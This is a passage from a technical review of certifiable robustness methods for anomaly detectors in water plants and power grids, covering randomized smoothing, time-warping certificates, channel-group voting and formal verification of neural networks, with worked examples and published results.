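Ten passes guarantee almost nothing, because all ten noisy copies would get the same label about once in 1,000 trials even if the true share of copies with that label were 50.1%. After that, successive tenfold increases in passes strengthen the guarantee by smaller and smaller amounts.

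*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies running time as smoothing's main weakness, and *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) also describes its computation as the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues choose the number of passes separately for each input, which made certification more than three times faster and reduced the certified radius by at most 0.05.

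A radius of 1.23 has to cover the whole input. Suppose a detector for SWaT reads 50 seconds of 51 channels, or 2,550 values, each scaled so that its channel has a standard deviation of 1. The L2 size of a change grows with the square root of the number of values it touches, so 1,000 passes can cover at most:

- 0.024 standard deviations on every value (1.23/√2,550)
- 0.17 standard deviations on one channel throughout the 50 seconds (1.23/√50)
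- 1.23 standard deviations on one channel for a single second

These are limits for the case in which every noisy copy gives the same answer, and real certificates would be smaller.

Small calibration errors and slight drifts fit inside these limits, but most deliberate falsifications don't. In the three-channel example, the attacker reported a tank level of 0.55 instead of 0.80. If that level normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the change is 2.5 standard deviations, which is too large for the guarantee to cover even for one second. Over 50 seconds, its L2 size is 17.7, 14 times the limit. Covering it with 1,000 passes would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7, and no detector could recognise a tank's behaviour under that much noise.

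An engineer can shift some protection from one kind of attack to the other by choosing a different percentile. If the detector compares the 90th percentile with the threshold, it raises an alarm once just over 10% of the copies score above it. With 1,000 passes, the largest provable radius against hiding an attack rises from 1.23 to 1.87, while the radius against provoking a false alarm falls to 0.59. The detector would also raise more alarms in normal operation unless the engineer raised the threshold, which would undo some of the gain.

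### A distance that tolerates shifts in time

L2 size treats a harmless delay as a large change. Suppose a valve opens and a reading goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, but the network delivers 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The L2 distance between the two is 1, although only the timing differs. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first matches up the moments of the two signals in the most favourable way, keeping their order, and then measures what difference remains:

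$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,x')=\min_{\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}|x_i-x'_j|^2},$$

where π is a list of matched moments. For the two signals above, DTW is 0.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, May 2026) presents what it describes as the first certificate in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. It starts with the percentile guarantee, which gives an L2 radius *r*, and converts it to a DTW guarantee using the Keogh lower bound, a quick underestimate of DTW. The bound uses an envelope around the true signal, which at each moment *i* runs from the lowest to the highest value the signal takes within *w* steps before or after. Only the parts of a falsified signal outside the envelope count towards the bound.

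Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance from the signal to the further edge of the envelope at moment *i*, $R=\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$ the total room inside the envelope, and *M* the largest single $\Delta_i$. The published DTW radius is

$$e=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r\le R,\\[2pt] \sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M & \text{if } r>R.\end{cases}$$

The radius is zero when *r* ≤ *R* because a falsified signal could then fall outside the L2 guarantee while staying inside the envelope. In a plant, *R* easily reaches *r*. With Liu and colleagues' settings of 50 time steps, a window *w* of four steps, 1,000 passes and noise of 0.5, *r* is at most 1.23. A single channel that moves by 0.17 standard deviations within every four steps is enough to reduce the radius to zero. With 51 channels, an average movement of 0.024 standard deviations is enough.

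The problem is worse for a pump that switches on or off. The two states of an on/off channel are always at least two standard deviations apart, and a switch away from the window's edges widens the envelope at eight moments, so *R* is at least 2 × √8, or about 5.7. Any window containing such a switch therefore gets no certificate. Attackers often cause these switches, and a detector most needs to be reliable in these windows.

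The formula's proof also wrongly assumes that an attacker can leave the L2 guarantee with the smallest excess by putting all of it into one moment. Spreading the excess over all moments, in proportion to the room in the envelope, requires less excess and lowers the bound to *r* − *R*. The published formula never gives less than *r* − *R* and often gives much more.

For example, if a level rises by 0.1 standard deviations a second for 50 seconds, the alignment window is one second, and the L2 radius *r* is 0.777, then *R* is 0.707 and the published formula gives a DTW radius of 0.24. A falsified level that runs one second ahead of the true one and 0.01 too high is 0.778 away in L2, just outside the proven radius, but only 0.17 away in DTW. It therefore falls within the published DTW radius even though the proof does not cover it. The corrected radius, *r* − *R*, is 0.07, which excludes it.

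Even with the correction, the certificate does not protect against any attack that the L2 guarantee missed, because the conversion relies on every signal within the DTW radius also lying within the L2 radius. The certificate restates part of the L2 guarantee in a distance that suits time series better, but it does not extend that guarantee to larger delays.

The guarantee also applies only within the alignment window. The Keogh bound is a valid underestimate only if the matching may shift moments by at most *w* steps. *Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) includes this condition in its theorem, and *A Machine-Checked Theory of Dynamic Time Warping in Lean 4* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the bound for matchings restricted in this way. With a window of four steps, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who delays a reading by ten seconds or replays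 an earlier day, even if the unrestricted DTW distance between the two signals is zero. Widening the window makes the envelope wider and the radius smaller. On server data, going from two steps to ten reduced the share of stretches with a certificate from 82.75% to 71.05%.

### What the time-warping experiments measured

Liu and colleagues smoothed three detectors without retraining them and tested them on public datasets from spacecraft, servers, card payments, water quality and other sources. They also put a denoising step before each detector, which doesn't affect the proof. None of the datasets came from a plant test bed such as SWaT, WADI or BATADAL. The nearest was the water-quality set, with nine channels and anomalies in 1.05% of the test data. A selection of the results shows how little the share of certified stretches says about detection:

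| Dataset and detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Stretches certified | Mean DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water quality, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| Water quality, TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.07% | 0.120 |
| Water quality, COUTA | 0.515 | 0.598 | 95.18% | 0.070 |
| Spacecraft (SMAP), COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
| Card payments, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

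A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A program that never raised an alarm would be certified on 100% of any dataset. On the card payments, COUTA had a certificate for nearly every stretch but was useless as a detector. The 99.46% for water quality should therefore be read alongside an F1 of 0.513, and the F1 scores are point-adjusted, which can make a poor detector look good.

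The radii are also small. The mean of 0.189 corresponds to offsetting one steady channel by about 0.027 standard deviations throughout the 50 steps. Some radii are larger than the method can prove. The DTW radius can never exceed the L2 radius, which is at most 1.23 with 1,000 passes, yet the paper reports maximum radii of up to 2.35 at the same noise level. The calculation may not have allowed for the limited number of passes. The averages are well below the limit, but they are probably too high because they come from the same calculation and the flawed formula.

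Liu and colleagues also attacked the COUTA detector with a method designed for DTW, allowing changes of up to 1.0:

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | L2-certified smoothing, attacked | DTW-certified smoothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft (MSL) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water quality | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
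| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

No certificate applied in this test because the attack's limit of 1.0 exceeded the certified radii. The paper gives an average certified radius of 0.5, but its own results for COUTA on these datasets list averages between 0.057 and 0.177 and maximums between 0.36 and 0.53. The scores measure performance against one published attack, and a better attack could lower them.

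The advantage over L2-certified smoothing can't come from the DTW certificate either, because computing a certificate doesn't change a detector's output. It probably comes from the median and the denoising step. Three of the four gains are between 0.07 and 0.11, but the undefended COUTA's F1 on the server data is 0.675 in one of the paper's tables and 0.575 in another. Only the gain on UCR-1, a single-channel dataset, is clearly larger than that difference.

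### Network traffic and on/off values

An attacker can change some features of network traffic at will and others not at all. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (not the Li of the power-grid study), added noise only to the features that a remote attacker sets directly, such as ports, packet sizes and header flags. The detectors were two eight-billion-parameter language models that read a text description of each connection and name the type of traffic. The study covered three public datasets, each with 14 to 27 directly controllable features, and used 200 passes per decision.

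Training on noisy data had the largest effect on certified accuracy. On two of the datasets, models trained only on clean traffic were correct and certified at an L2 radius of 0.05 for 14% to 57% of connections, and training on noisy copies raised this range to 68% to 100%. On the third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the same training gave only 4% and 10%, and doubling the number of noisy copies raised these to 76% and 69%. But doubling the copies lowered one model's figure on another dataset from 76% to 61%, so each plant or network would need its own tuning.

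The case for restricting the noise is weaker. With noise of 0.25, restricted smoothing beat smoothing over all features by up to 72 percentage points, but that comparison used models trained only for restricted noise. Against models trained for noise on every feature, restricted smoothing led by 4 to 19 points on one dataset and lost by 17 points on another with one of the two models. When Li tested the models trained for noise on every feature, the average was 72% with noise restricted to randomly chosen features and 70% with noise restricted to the attacker's features.

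Li's treatment of features that can't change gradually is the part most relevant to plants. The method handles them in three ways:

- **Counts**, such as the number of packets, move in steps of at most 0.0001 on the scaled range, so rounding hardly matters.
- **Flags** are 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of 1. The reported radii of 0.05 to 0.15 are too small to allow a flip.
- **Categories** become numbers in a list. A protocol with three options moves in steps of 0.5, and a service with 66 options in steps of about 0.015.

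The guarantee does not cover an attacker who flips a flag, because a flip falls outside the radius. Li rightly argues that this makes the guarantee conservative for flags. Random noise of 0.25 pushes a flag past the midpoint in only about one copy in 44, so the vote gives little information about the effect of a flip. For categories, coverage depends on the arbitrary order of the list, since neighbouring services are 0.015 apart and those at opposite ends are 1 apart. Li leaves a rigorous certificate for mixed data to future work.

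A reported pump state has the same problem as a flag, and about half of SWaT's 51 channels report such actuator states. In theory, more noise would help. With noise of 1.00, one model's median radius on the HIKARI-2021 dataset was 1.826, enough to cover three flipped flags on a scale of 0 to 1. That is the largest radius 200 passes can certify, so for most connections the model classified every noisy copy the same way, and more passes would have raised the radius. This model stayed 100% accurate at every noise level, which suggests that the dataset is easy. On RT-IoT2022, the model whose results Li lists at all three noise levels never had a median radius above 0.14 with the standard training.

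Li also compared the certificates with the result of an actual attack, which limited the largest change to any feature (the L-infinity size). The certificates use L2 size, so a certificate at radius 0.05 doesn't cover an attacker who moves all 14 features by 0.05, because that change has an L2 size of 0.187. The last column accounts for this difference. Its zeros appear because the certified radius can't exceed 0.456 with 200 passes and noise of 0.25, while changing every feature by 0.15 gives an L2 size of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.75 on the other.

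| Dataset and largest change per feature | Correct labels that survived the attack | Certified at an L2 radius of the same number | Certified against the attack's full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% | 0% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 100% | 70.0% | 0% |

Part of the gap arises because the first column counts only connections that the detector labelled correctly before the attack, while the other two count all connections. The attack was also weak, because Li computed it on a set of decision trees and transferred the results to the language models. An attack aimed at the smoothed detector could lower the first column considerably. With a change of 0.05 per feature, however, it could not push the share of correctly labelled connections below 55.0% on CIC-IDS-2018 or 65.0% on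 HIKARI-2021, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. At 0.15, the proof guarantees no minimum.

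## Can a guarantee cover an attacker who fully controls a few sensors?

A guarantee can cover this attacker if the attacker controls few enough sensors and the others show signs of the attack. Randomized ablation classifies many copies of the input, each with most channels hidden at random, and takes a majority vote. Feature partition aggregation gives each of several models its own channels and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Both guarantees depend on how many channels the attacker can change, not on how far the values move. But many attacks on a plant are visible in only a few channels, so a majority vote would miss them. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method on plant or grid data.

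### Counting channels

An intruder who takes over a PLC, or the network link behind it, can report any value for the channels that pass through it. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey of control theory, notes that attacks can have severe safety consequences even when they affect only a few of a system's computing nodes. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compares power-grid attackers who control 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the sensors and change only those channels.

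An L0 certificate can cover an attacker who fully controls a few sensors, because it limits how many inputs change but not the size of each change. An L2 certificate may fail here, since one badly falsified tank level can exceed its radius. In a plant, the L0 certificate should count channels rather than individual readings, because an attacker who controls one sensor can change all 50 of its readings in a 50-second window. It then covers a flipped pump state, a reading delayed by ten seconds, or a replay of last week's data, as long as the attack changes no more channels than the certificate allows.

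### Hiding most channels at random

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, replaced the noise of randomized smoothing with missing data. For each vote, their method keeps a random set of *k* of the *d* input values, marks the rest as missing and classifies what remains. Suppose an attacker has captured ρ of a plant's *d* channels. A vote can change only if its random set includes at least one of them, and the share of sets that do is

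$$\Delta = 1-\binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

The attacker can therefore shift the vote share by at most Δ. If the share for "attack" exceeds one half by more than Δ, the alarm stays on no matter what the attacker writes to the captured channels.

When each vote uses 5 of the 51 channels and 3 channels are captured, the chance Δ that a vote includes a captured channel is 0.27. The guarantee then requires at least 77% of the votes to be for "attack". With 6 captured channels it requires 98%, and with 7 even a unanimous vote is not enough. Using 10 channels per vote would give the detector more data, but the guarantee could then cover at most 3 captured channels.

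The mark for a missing reading has to differ from every real reading, or the detector would confuse a pump whose reading is missing with one that is off. Levine and Feizi solved this by writing each value *s* between 0 and 1 as the pair (*s*, 1 − *s*) and a missing value as (0, 0).

The tests of this method used only images. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, keeping 45 pixels per vote gave 96.7% accuracy, and for more than half of the images, changing up to 8 pixels could not alter the label. The attack used in the tests had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the method may withstand larger changes than it guarantees. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network, and the median guarantee was 16 pixels. Each prediction took about 11,000 passes through the network, and each guarantee held with 95% confidence.

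### One vote per group of channels

Feature partition aggregation needs far fewer passes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the input channels into non-overlapping groups, train one model on each group and combine the models' predictions by vote. An attacker who controls one channel can therefore change at most one vote. The method uses no random sampling, so its guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic.

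The proof takes a few lines. Suppose *A* groups vote "attack" and *N* vote "normal" on the true readings, and the attacker captures *c* groups and dictates their votes. At worst, all *c* had voted "attack" and now vote "normal". The count becomes *A* − *c* against *N* + *c*, and the alarm stays on if

$$A-c>N+c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c<\frac{A-N}{2}.$$

Suppose a plant has 51 channels in 17 groups of 3, and the groups vote 13 to 4 for "attack". If the attacker captures 4 groups, the vote is still at least 9 to 8. With 5 captured groups it could be 8 to 9, so the vote tolerates 4 captured groups. Randomized ablation with 3 channels per vote and the same vote share would tolerate any 4 captured channels. The group vote does too, and it also tolerates 12 captured channels if they fill exactly 4 groups.

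An engineer should therefore group together the channels that a single break-in would likely capture. Suppose an intruder captures a PLC with nine channels. The intruder controls nine of the 17 votes, a majority, if each channel belongs to a different group, but only three votes if the nine channels fill three groups.

The simplest such division is one group per PLC. In a six-stage plant with one PLC per stage, an attacker who captures one PLC can change a 5 to 1 vote for "attack" to 4 to 2 at worst, so the alarm stays on. An attacker who captures two could make it 3 to 3, and the alarm then stays on only if the engineer has decided that a tie raises an alarm.

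This division does not protect against an intruder in the historian, or anywhere else the data from all PLCs come together, because that intruder controls every group.

The votes can also help with diagnosis. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that anomaly detectors don't identify the manipulated sensor or actuator, which makes it hard for operators to find the cause. A list of the groups that flagged an anomaly would narrow the search, although a group the attacker controls could mislead the operators.

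### Attacks that only a few groups notice

The 5 to 1 vote depends on the attack showing up in nearly every stage, but most attacks on SWaT target a single point in a single stage. If an attack shows up only in that stage and the next, the vote is 4 to 2 for "normal", and the majority misses the attack even though the attacker has falsified nothing. The wrong answer would also be certified, because an attacker with one captured PLC could not change it to an alarm.

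A more sensitive rule raises an alarm whenever at least *t* groups object. Suppose *m* groups would object to an attack if their readings were true, and the attacker captures *k* groups. The attacker can silence at most *k* objections, so at least *m* − *k* remain. An alarm is guaranteed if *m* − *k* ≥ *t*, or

$$m\ge t+k.$$

If *m* is smaller, an attacker who captures the right groups can avoid the alarm.

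The price is more false alarms. Suppose each of six groups wrongly objects in 1% of normal seconds, independently of the others:

| Objections needed for an alarm (*t*) | False alarms per day, at one decision a second | Groups that must notice the attack if one PLC is captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,060 | 2 |
| 2 | about 126 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.01 | 5 |

To bring the first row down to 126 false alarms a day, each group's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.024%. That would require higher thresholds, which miss more attacks. The other rows are probably too optimistic, because neighbouring stages are physically connected and a change in normal operation, like the one in SWaT's later recordings, could make several groups raise false alarms at once.

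Lowering *t* also makes it easier to provoke false alarms. An attacker who has captured *t* groups can set off the alarm, so *t* must be at least *k* + 1 to prevent this. Preventing both false alarms and suppressed alarms then requires at least 2*k* + 1 groups to notice a real attack. For a single captured PLC, that means three of the six stages, which is a demanding requirement when the attack targets one valve.

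Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) also moved the voting threshold in *RS-Del*, this time in a certified malware detector. They accepted weaker protection for harmless files because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious. A plant operator can't rely on that argument, because an attacker may want to provoke false alarms. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) treats the problem as a game in which the defender sets a separate threshold for each sensor, weighing false alarms against the damage from a successful attack, and the attacker then picks the best attack that avoids detection. A similar calculation could set the threshold for each group.

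No threshold helps if the attacker has captured every group that could have detected the attack. Shutting off a pump cuts the flow to the next stage, so that stage's group can detect it. Overfilling a tank while its outflow stays normal may leave no trace in other stages. The intruder needs control of the tank's stage to carry out this attack, so that stage's PLC is also the one most likely to be captured.

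Network traffic could supply another vote, which an intruder who has taken over only sensors doesn't control. However, traffic headers reveal little of what this intruder does. On real traffic from a power-grid control protocol, a header-only detector in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disturbed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the reported values.

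### What small groups lose

Small groups have one advantage: a prediction error on one channel raises an average over three channels more than an average over 51. But a small group can't check relations with channels outside it. A high tank level and the flows into and out of the tank may each be normal while their combination is impossible. If the level and the flows are in different groups, no model receives the combination. *GiBy* (2025), a detector for SWaT, relies on such relations and uses the PLCs' control logic to determine them. Using one group per PLC keeps the relations within a stage but loses those between stages, such as the SWaT rule that an upstream pump must run when the level in a later tank is low.

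In Hammoudeh and Lowd's results, accuracy falls as the groups shrink. The models predicted temperature from a weather dataset with 128 features, such as date, time and location, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C. The last three columns count only correct predictions that provably stayed correct under any change to the stated number of features.

| Groups | Correct | Certified, 1 feature | Certified, 2 features | Certified, 4 features |
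|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 0% |
| 11 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.6% | 39.0% |
| 21 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 48.8% |
| 127 | 23.4% | 23.0% | 22.5% | 21.6% |

With 127 groups, nearly every model had a single feature, and the vote was hardly better than always predicting the median temperature, which is correct 21.9% of the time. Even with only one captured feature, the best certified accuracy is about 15 points below the accuracy of a single undefended model.

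On the same data, randomized ablation had a median guarantee of one feature at 75.2% accuracy, compared with four features at 76.1% for the group vote. On a dataset of house prices, the medians were one feature for ablation and three for the group vote. Part of this lead comes from the models. Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees for the group vote but linear models for ablation, because ablation doesn't work well with trees. With linear models in both, the group vote's medians fell to three features for the weather and two for house prices. The group vote took 0.1 milliseconds per weather prediction, compared with 310 for ablation, because it ran 21 small models instead of up to 100,000 passes.

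Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, had already applied the idea to forests of decision trees. They divided the features into 2*b* + 1 groups and trained each tree on one group, so an attacker who changes *b* features leaves most trees untouched. They repeated this with several random divisions. The table compares an ordinary Random Forest with their forest for *b* = 5 (11 groups). The accuracies are true worst cases, because they searched all the changes that could affect a tree's decision.

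| Dataset | Random Forest: 0, 1 and 2 features changed | Partitioned forest: 0, 1 and 2 features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (57 features) | 0.96, 0.58, 0.18 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.77 |
| Wine (13 features) | 0.98, 0.87, 0.15 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.79 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 0.96, 0.91, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 |

Where an ordinary forest depends on a few features, as with spam, both the gain and the loss of accuracy on clean data are large. Plant channels may behave differently because many of them measure the same physical process and partly duplicate one another, which should help small groups of channels.

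Overlapping groups can recover some of the lost relations, but if each channel belongs to *s* groups, *k* captured channels can change up to *s* × *k* votes. With one model for each of the 15 pairs of PLCs in a six-stage plant, a single captured PLC could change five votes, so an alarm would be certain only if *t* + 5 models voted for one. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's ten runs on the weather data with 11 groups' worth of features, overlap raised the share of predictions certified against one changed feature from 78.9% to 80.7%, but lowered the share certified against five from 19.4% to 17.5%.

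### How far the results carry over to plants and grids

Tables of weather and house-price data resemble plant data more than images do, because their columns have different units and types. But the models trained on those tables learned from labelled examples, while most plant detectors train only on normal data. In a plant, each group of sensors would need its own anomaly score and threshold, and nobody seems to have measured how many SWaT or WADI attacks this approach would detect.

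The closest work on grids defends against other kinds of attackers. Hoque and colleagues attacked a Random Forest that combines grid measurements with network traffic. On clean data, its macro F1 was 0.88 or 0.96, depending on how they split the data. Their adaptive attacks cut it to 0.67, and the strongest version cut it to 0.34. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing recovered part of the loss. Hoque and colleagues describe these attacks as infeasible in a real grid, so the experiment is weak evidence about an intruder who controls a few real sensors.

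The number of groups that a majority vote needs is discouragingly large for a grid. The weakest attacker in Islam and colleagues' comparison holds 10% of the sensors, which would be about 19 of the 186 measurements on the 118-bus grid that Li and colleagues used. If those 19 are scattered, the vote needs at least 39 groups of about five measurements each, and all 39 have to recognise the attack. The attacker in Li and colleagues' training data controls at least 70 measurements, and even 70 would require 141 groups of one or two measurements each. Fewer groups would be needed if they were drawn by substation and the attacker's measurements came from only a few substations.

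Control theory offers another approach where engineers have a good mathematical model of the process. *Sparsity in control problems* reviews methods for secure state estimation, which work out the true state of a system even when an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors. These methods use the equations of the process instead of trained models, so they keep the relations between stages. Attacks through actuators, such as false commands to a pump, have received less attention in that literature.

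## What can formal verification prove about a trained detector?

Formal verification can prove that a trained network makes the same decision for every input in a stated region. A verifier works from the network's weights, so its proof doesn't need the random noise used in randomized smoothing or have that method's small chance of error. Most published proofs for industrial systems are for neural networks that assess power grids, none of which are attack detectors. There seems to be no published proof for a detector trained on SWaT, WADI or BATADAL.

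Testing can't replace such a proof because there are too many possible inputs. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues point out in *Closing the Loop* (2022) that dividing each of ten inputs into ten steps gives 10 billion combinations to simulate. SWaT has 51 channels, so a detector that reads all of them has far more combinations to test.

### A small network worked by hand

A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and the behaviour required in that region, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". For a detector, the region usually surrounds one reading. If the reading belongs to an attack, the verifier checks whether the lowest anomaly score in the region stays above the alarm threshold. If the reading is normal, it checks whether the highest score stays below the threshold.

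Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Suppose a detector reads *a*, the deviation of a tank's level from its usual value, and *b*, the same for the inflow. It has two units and raises an alarm if its score exceeds 0.12:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad \text{score}=h_1+h_2 .$$

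On a normal day both deviations are 0, and so is the score. Could an attacker who shifts each reading by at most 0.05 provoke a false alarm? Interval propagation answers by pushing ranges through the network:

1. *a* and *b* each lie between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. The sums *a* − *b* and *a* + *b* each lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1.
4. The score lies between 0 and 0.2.

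Since 0.2 is above the threshold, this gives no proof. But the score can't reach 0.2, because the first unit outputs 0.1 only if *b* is −0.05 and the second only if *b* is +0.05. Interval propagation ignores that both units read the same inflow, and in deep networks the resulting overestimates multiply. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that, on 16 benchmark problems with handwritten digits, the gap between the interval bound and the smallest safety margin they could find by sampling was at least 200,000 times that margin.

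A tighter method expresses each bound in terms of the inputs. If a unit's sum *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, its output never exceeds the straight line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), which here is 0.5(*z* + 0.1). Adding the two lines cancels *b* and leaves *a* + 0.1, so the upper bound on the score is 0.15, which is still too high.

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem according to whether a unit is on or off:

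- If *a* − *b* is negative, the first unit is off and the second outputs at most 0.1. This case is settled.
- If *a* − *b* is not negative, the first unit outputs exactly *a* − *b*, but the straight-line bound on the score is still 0.15, so the second unit has to be split too.
  - If *a* + *b* is negative, the score is *a* − *b*, at most 0.1.
  - Otherwise the score is (*a* − *b*) + (*a* + *b*) = 2*a*, again at most 0.1.

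Every case stays below 0.12, so no change of up to 0.05 can cause a false alarm.

Mixed-integer linear programming hands the same search to a general solver, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints while some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit that could be on or off gets a variable *r* that is 1 for on and 0 for off:

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,r,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-r),\quad r\in\{0,1\}.$$

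These constraints force *h* = *z* when *r* = 1 and *h* = 0 when *r* = 0. If the solver lets *r* take any value between 0 and 1, it recovers the straight-line bound. It then fixes the *r* variables at 0 or 1, one at a time, and drops every branch that the bound already settles.

In the worst case the solver has to try every combination of states for the undecided units, and 150 such units have about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Interval propagation gives loose bounds, but it takes little compute and reduces the number of combinations, because a unit whose interval doesn't cross zero needs no variable.

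A failed proof can also be useful, because it can produce an example of an attack that the detector misses. In the same network, an attack with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0 scores 0.20 and raises an alarm. If the attacker can change each reading by 0.05, they can report *a* = 0.05, which lowers the score to 0.10 without raising an alarm. The verifier would return that reading as a counterexample. For changes below 0.04, the alarm provably stays on. A solver can find this limit directly by minimising the size of the change that flips the decision.

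### Proofs about power-grid classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used mixed-integer programming to verify networks that label a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe. "Safe" means the grid stays within its limits even if any one line on a given list fails; the 14-bus grid also had to return to a steady state after small disturbances. The networks' inputs are mainly generator outputs and loads. The table shows the networks after 80% of their weights were set to zero. A counterexample is a nearby operating point that the network labels wrongly; they confirmed the error by computing the true label.

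| Grid | Inputs | ReLU units | Test accuracy | Test points with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% for changes up to 1%; 2.9% up to 10% |
| 14 buses | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | 3 of 1,500 for changes up to 1% |
| 162 buses, simplified power flow | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | 4.3% for changes up to 10% |
| 162 buses, full power flow | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 4.2% for changes up to 0.1%; 31.6% up to 1% |

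The 14-bus row is weaker than it looks because only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe, and the network recognised 12 of them. All three counterexamples flipped a "safe" label to "unsafe", so a change of 1% or less was enough to make the network misclassify a quarter of the safe points it had got right.

For the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis ran the verifier on the training data, added the 1,152 counterexamples it found to that data with correct labels, and retrained. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with a counterexample fell from 1.3% to 0.7% for changes up to 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% for changes up to 10%. This is better evidence than the retraining studies on the power-system testbed and SWaT, because Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for new counterexamples against the retrained network. They also recomputed each label from physics,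 whereas adversarial training keeps the original label.

Removing weights from the neural networks sped up the proofs. For the 9-bus grid, finding the largest region around a point where the network's output stays the same took an average of 5.5 seconds with the full network and 0.3 seconds with the sparse one, which was half a percentage point less accurate. The hardest query took 473 seconds with the full network and 2.1 seconds with the sparse one. Tightening the bounds with interval propagation first usually helped, but it increased the full network's time on that query to 818 seconds. For the 162-bus grid with simplified power flow, the solver had no answer for the full network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the sparse one.

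Adding physical constraints made the answers more realistic. Without them, the solver found that the 9-bus networks would accept wind power of up to 97.4% and 99.1% of the wind farm's capacity as safe, though the true limit was 92.5%. In the states it found, one generator would have had to absorb the surplus beyond its limits. When generation was required to match load within those limits, the answers fell to 90.3% and 89.0%.

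Formal verification could suit plants well. An engineer could add a rule checker's rules as constraints, so that the verifier excludes falsified readings that the checker would catch. Mixed-integer programming also represents a pump state exactly as 0 or 1. The verified region could let one sensor take any value in its range while the others stay as measured, a change far beyond the radius that smoothing can certify.

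### Other networks that researchers have verified

Grid operators sometimes use a neural network to estimate voltages where they have few sensors. Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, computed the worst error such an estimator can make. On a 34-node grid with three sensors, they allowed each voltage and current magnitude to be off by 0.05%, the sensors' normal tolerance. At every node, the worst case was larger than the largest error in the test data, so testing had underestimated it. They also looked for the smallest change in the measurements that causes a 1% voltage error. At the most sensitive node, it was 0.82%, 16 times the tolerance. That margin is reassuring for sensors working normally, but an attacker who controls a sensor could easily change its readings by 1%.

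Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, kept the proof manageable by allowing a network with 60 units to match the accuracy of one with 4,000.

Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, verified a classifier that predicts whether the generators of a 500-bus grid stay synchronised after a fault. For each operating point, they first ran a quick PGD attack to search for a change in label. If it found none, they tried linear bounds, then branch-and-bound. With changes of up to 5% to generation and loads, the attack changed the label for 63.4% of 1,000 random operating points. The linear bounds proved that the label could not change within this range for 29.7%, branch-and-bound proved the same for another 6.5%, and 0.4% remained unknown. A changed label isn't necessarily a mistake, since a 5% change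 can make the real grid unstable too.

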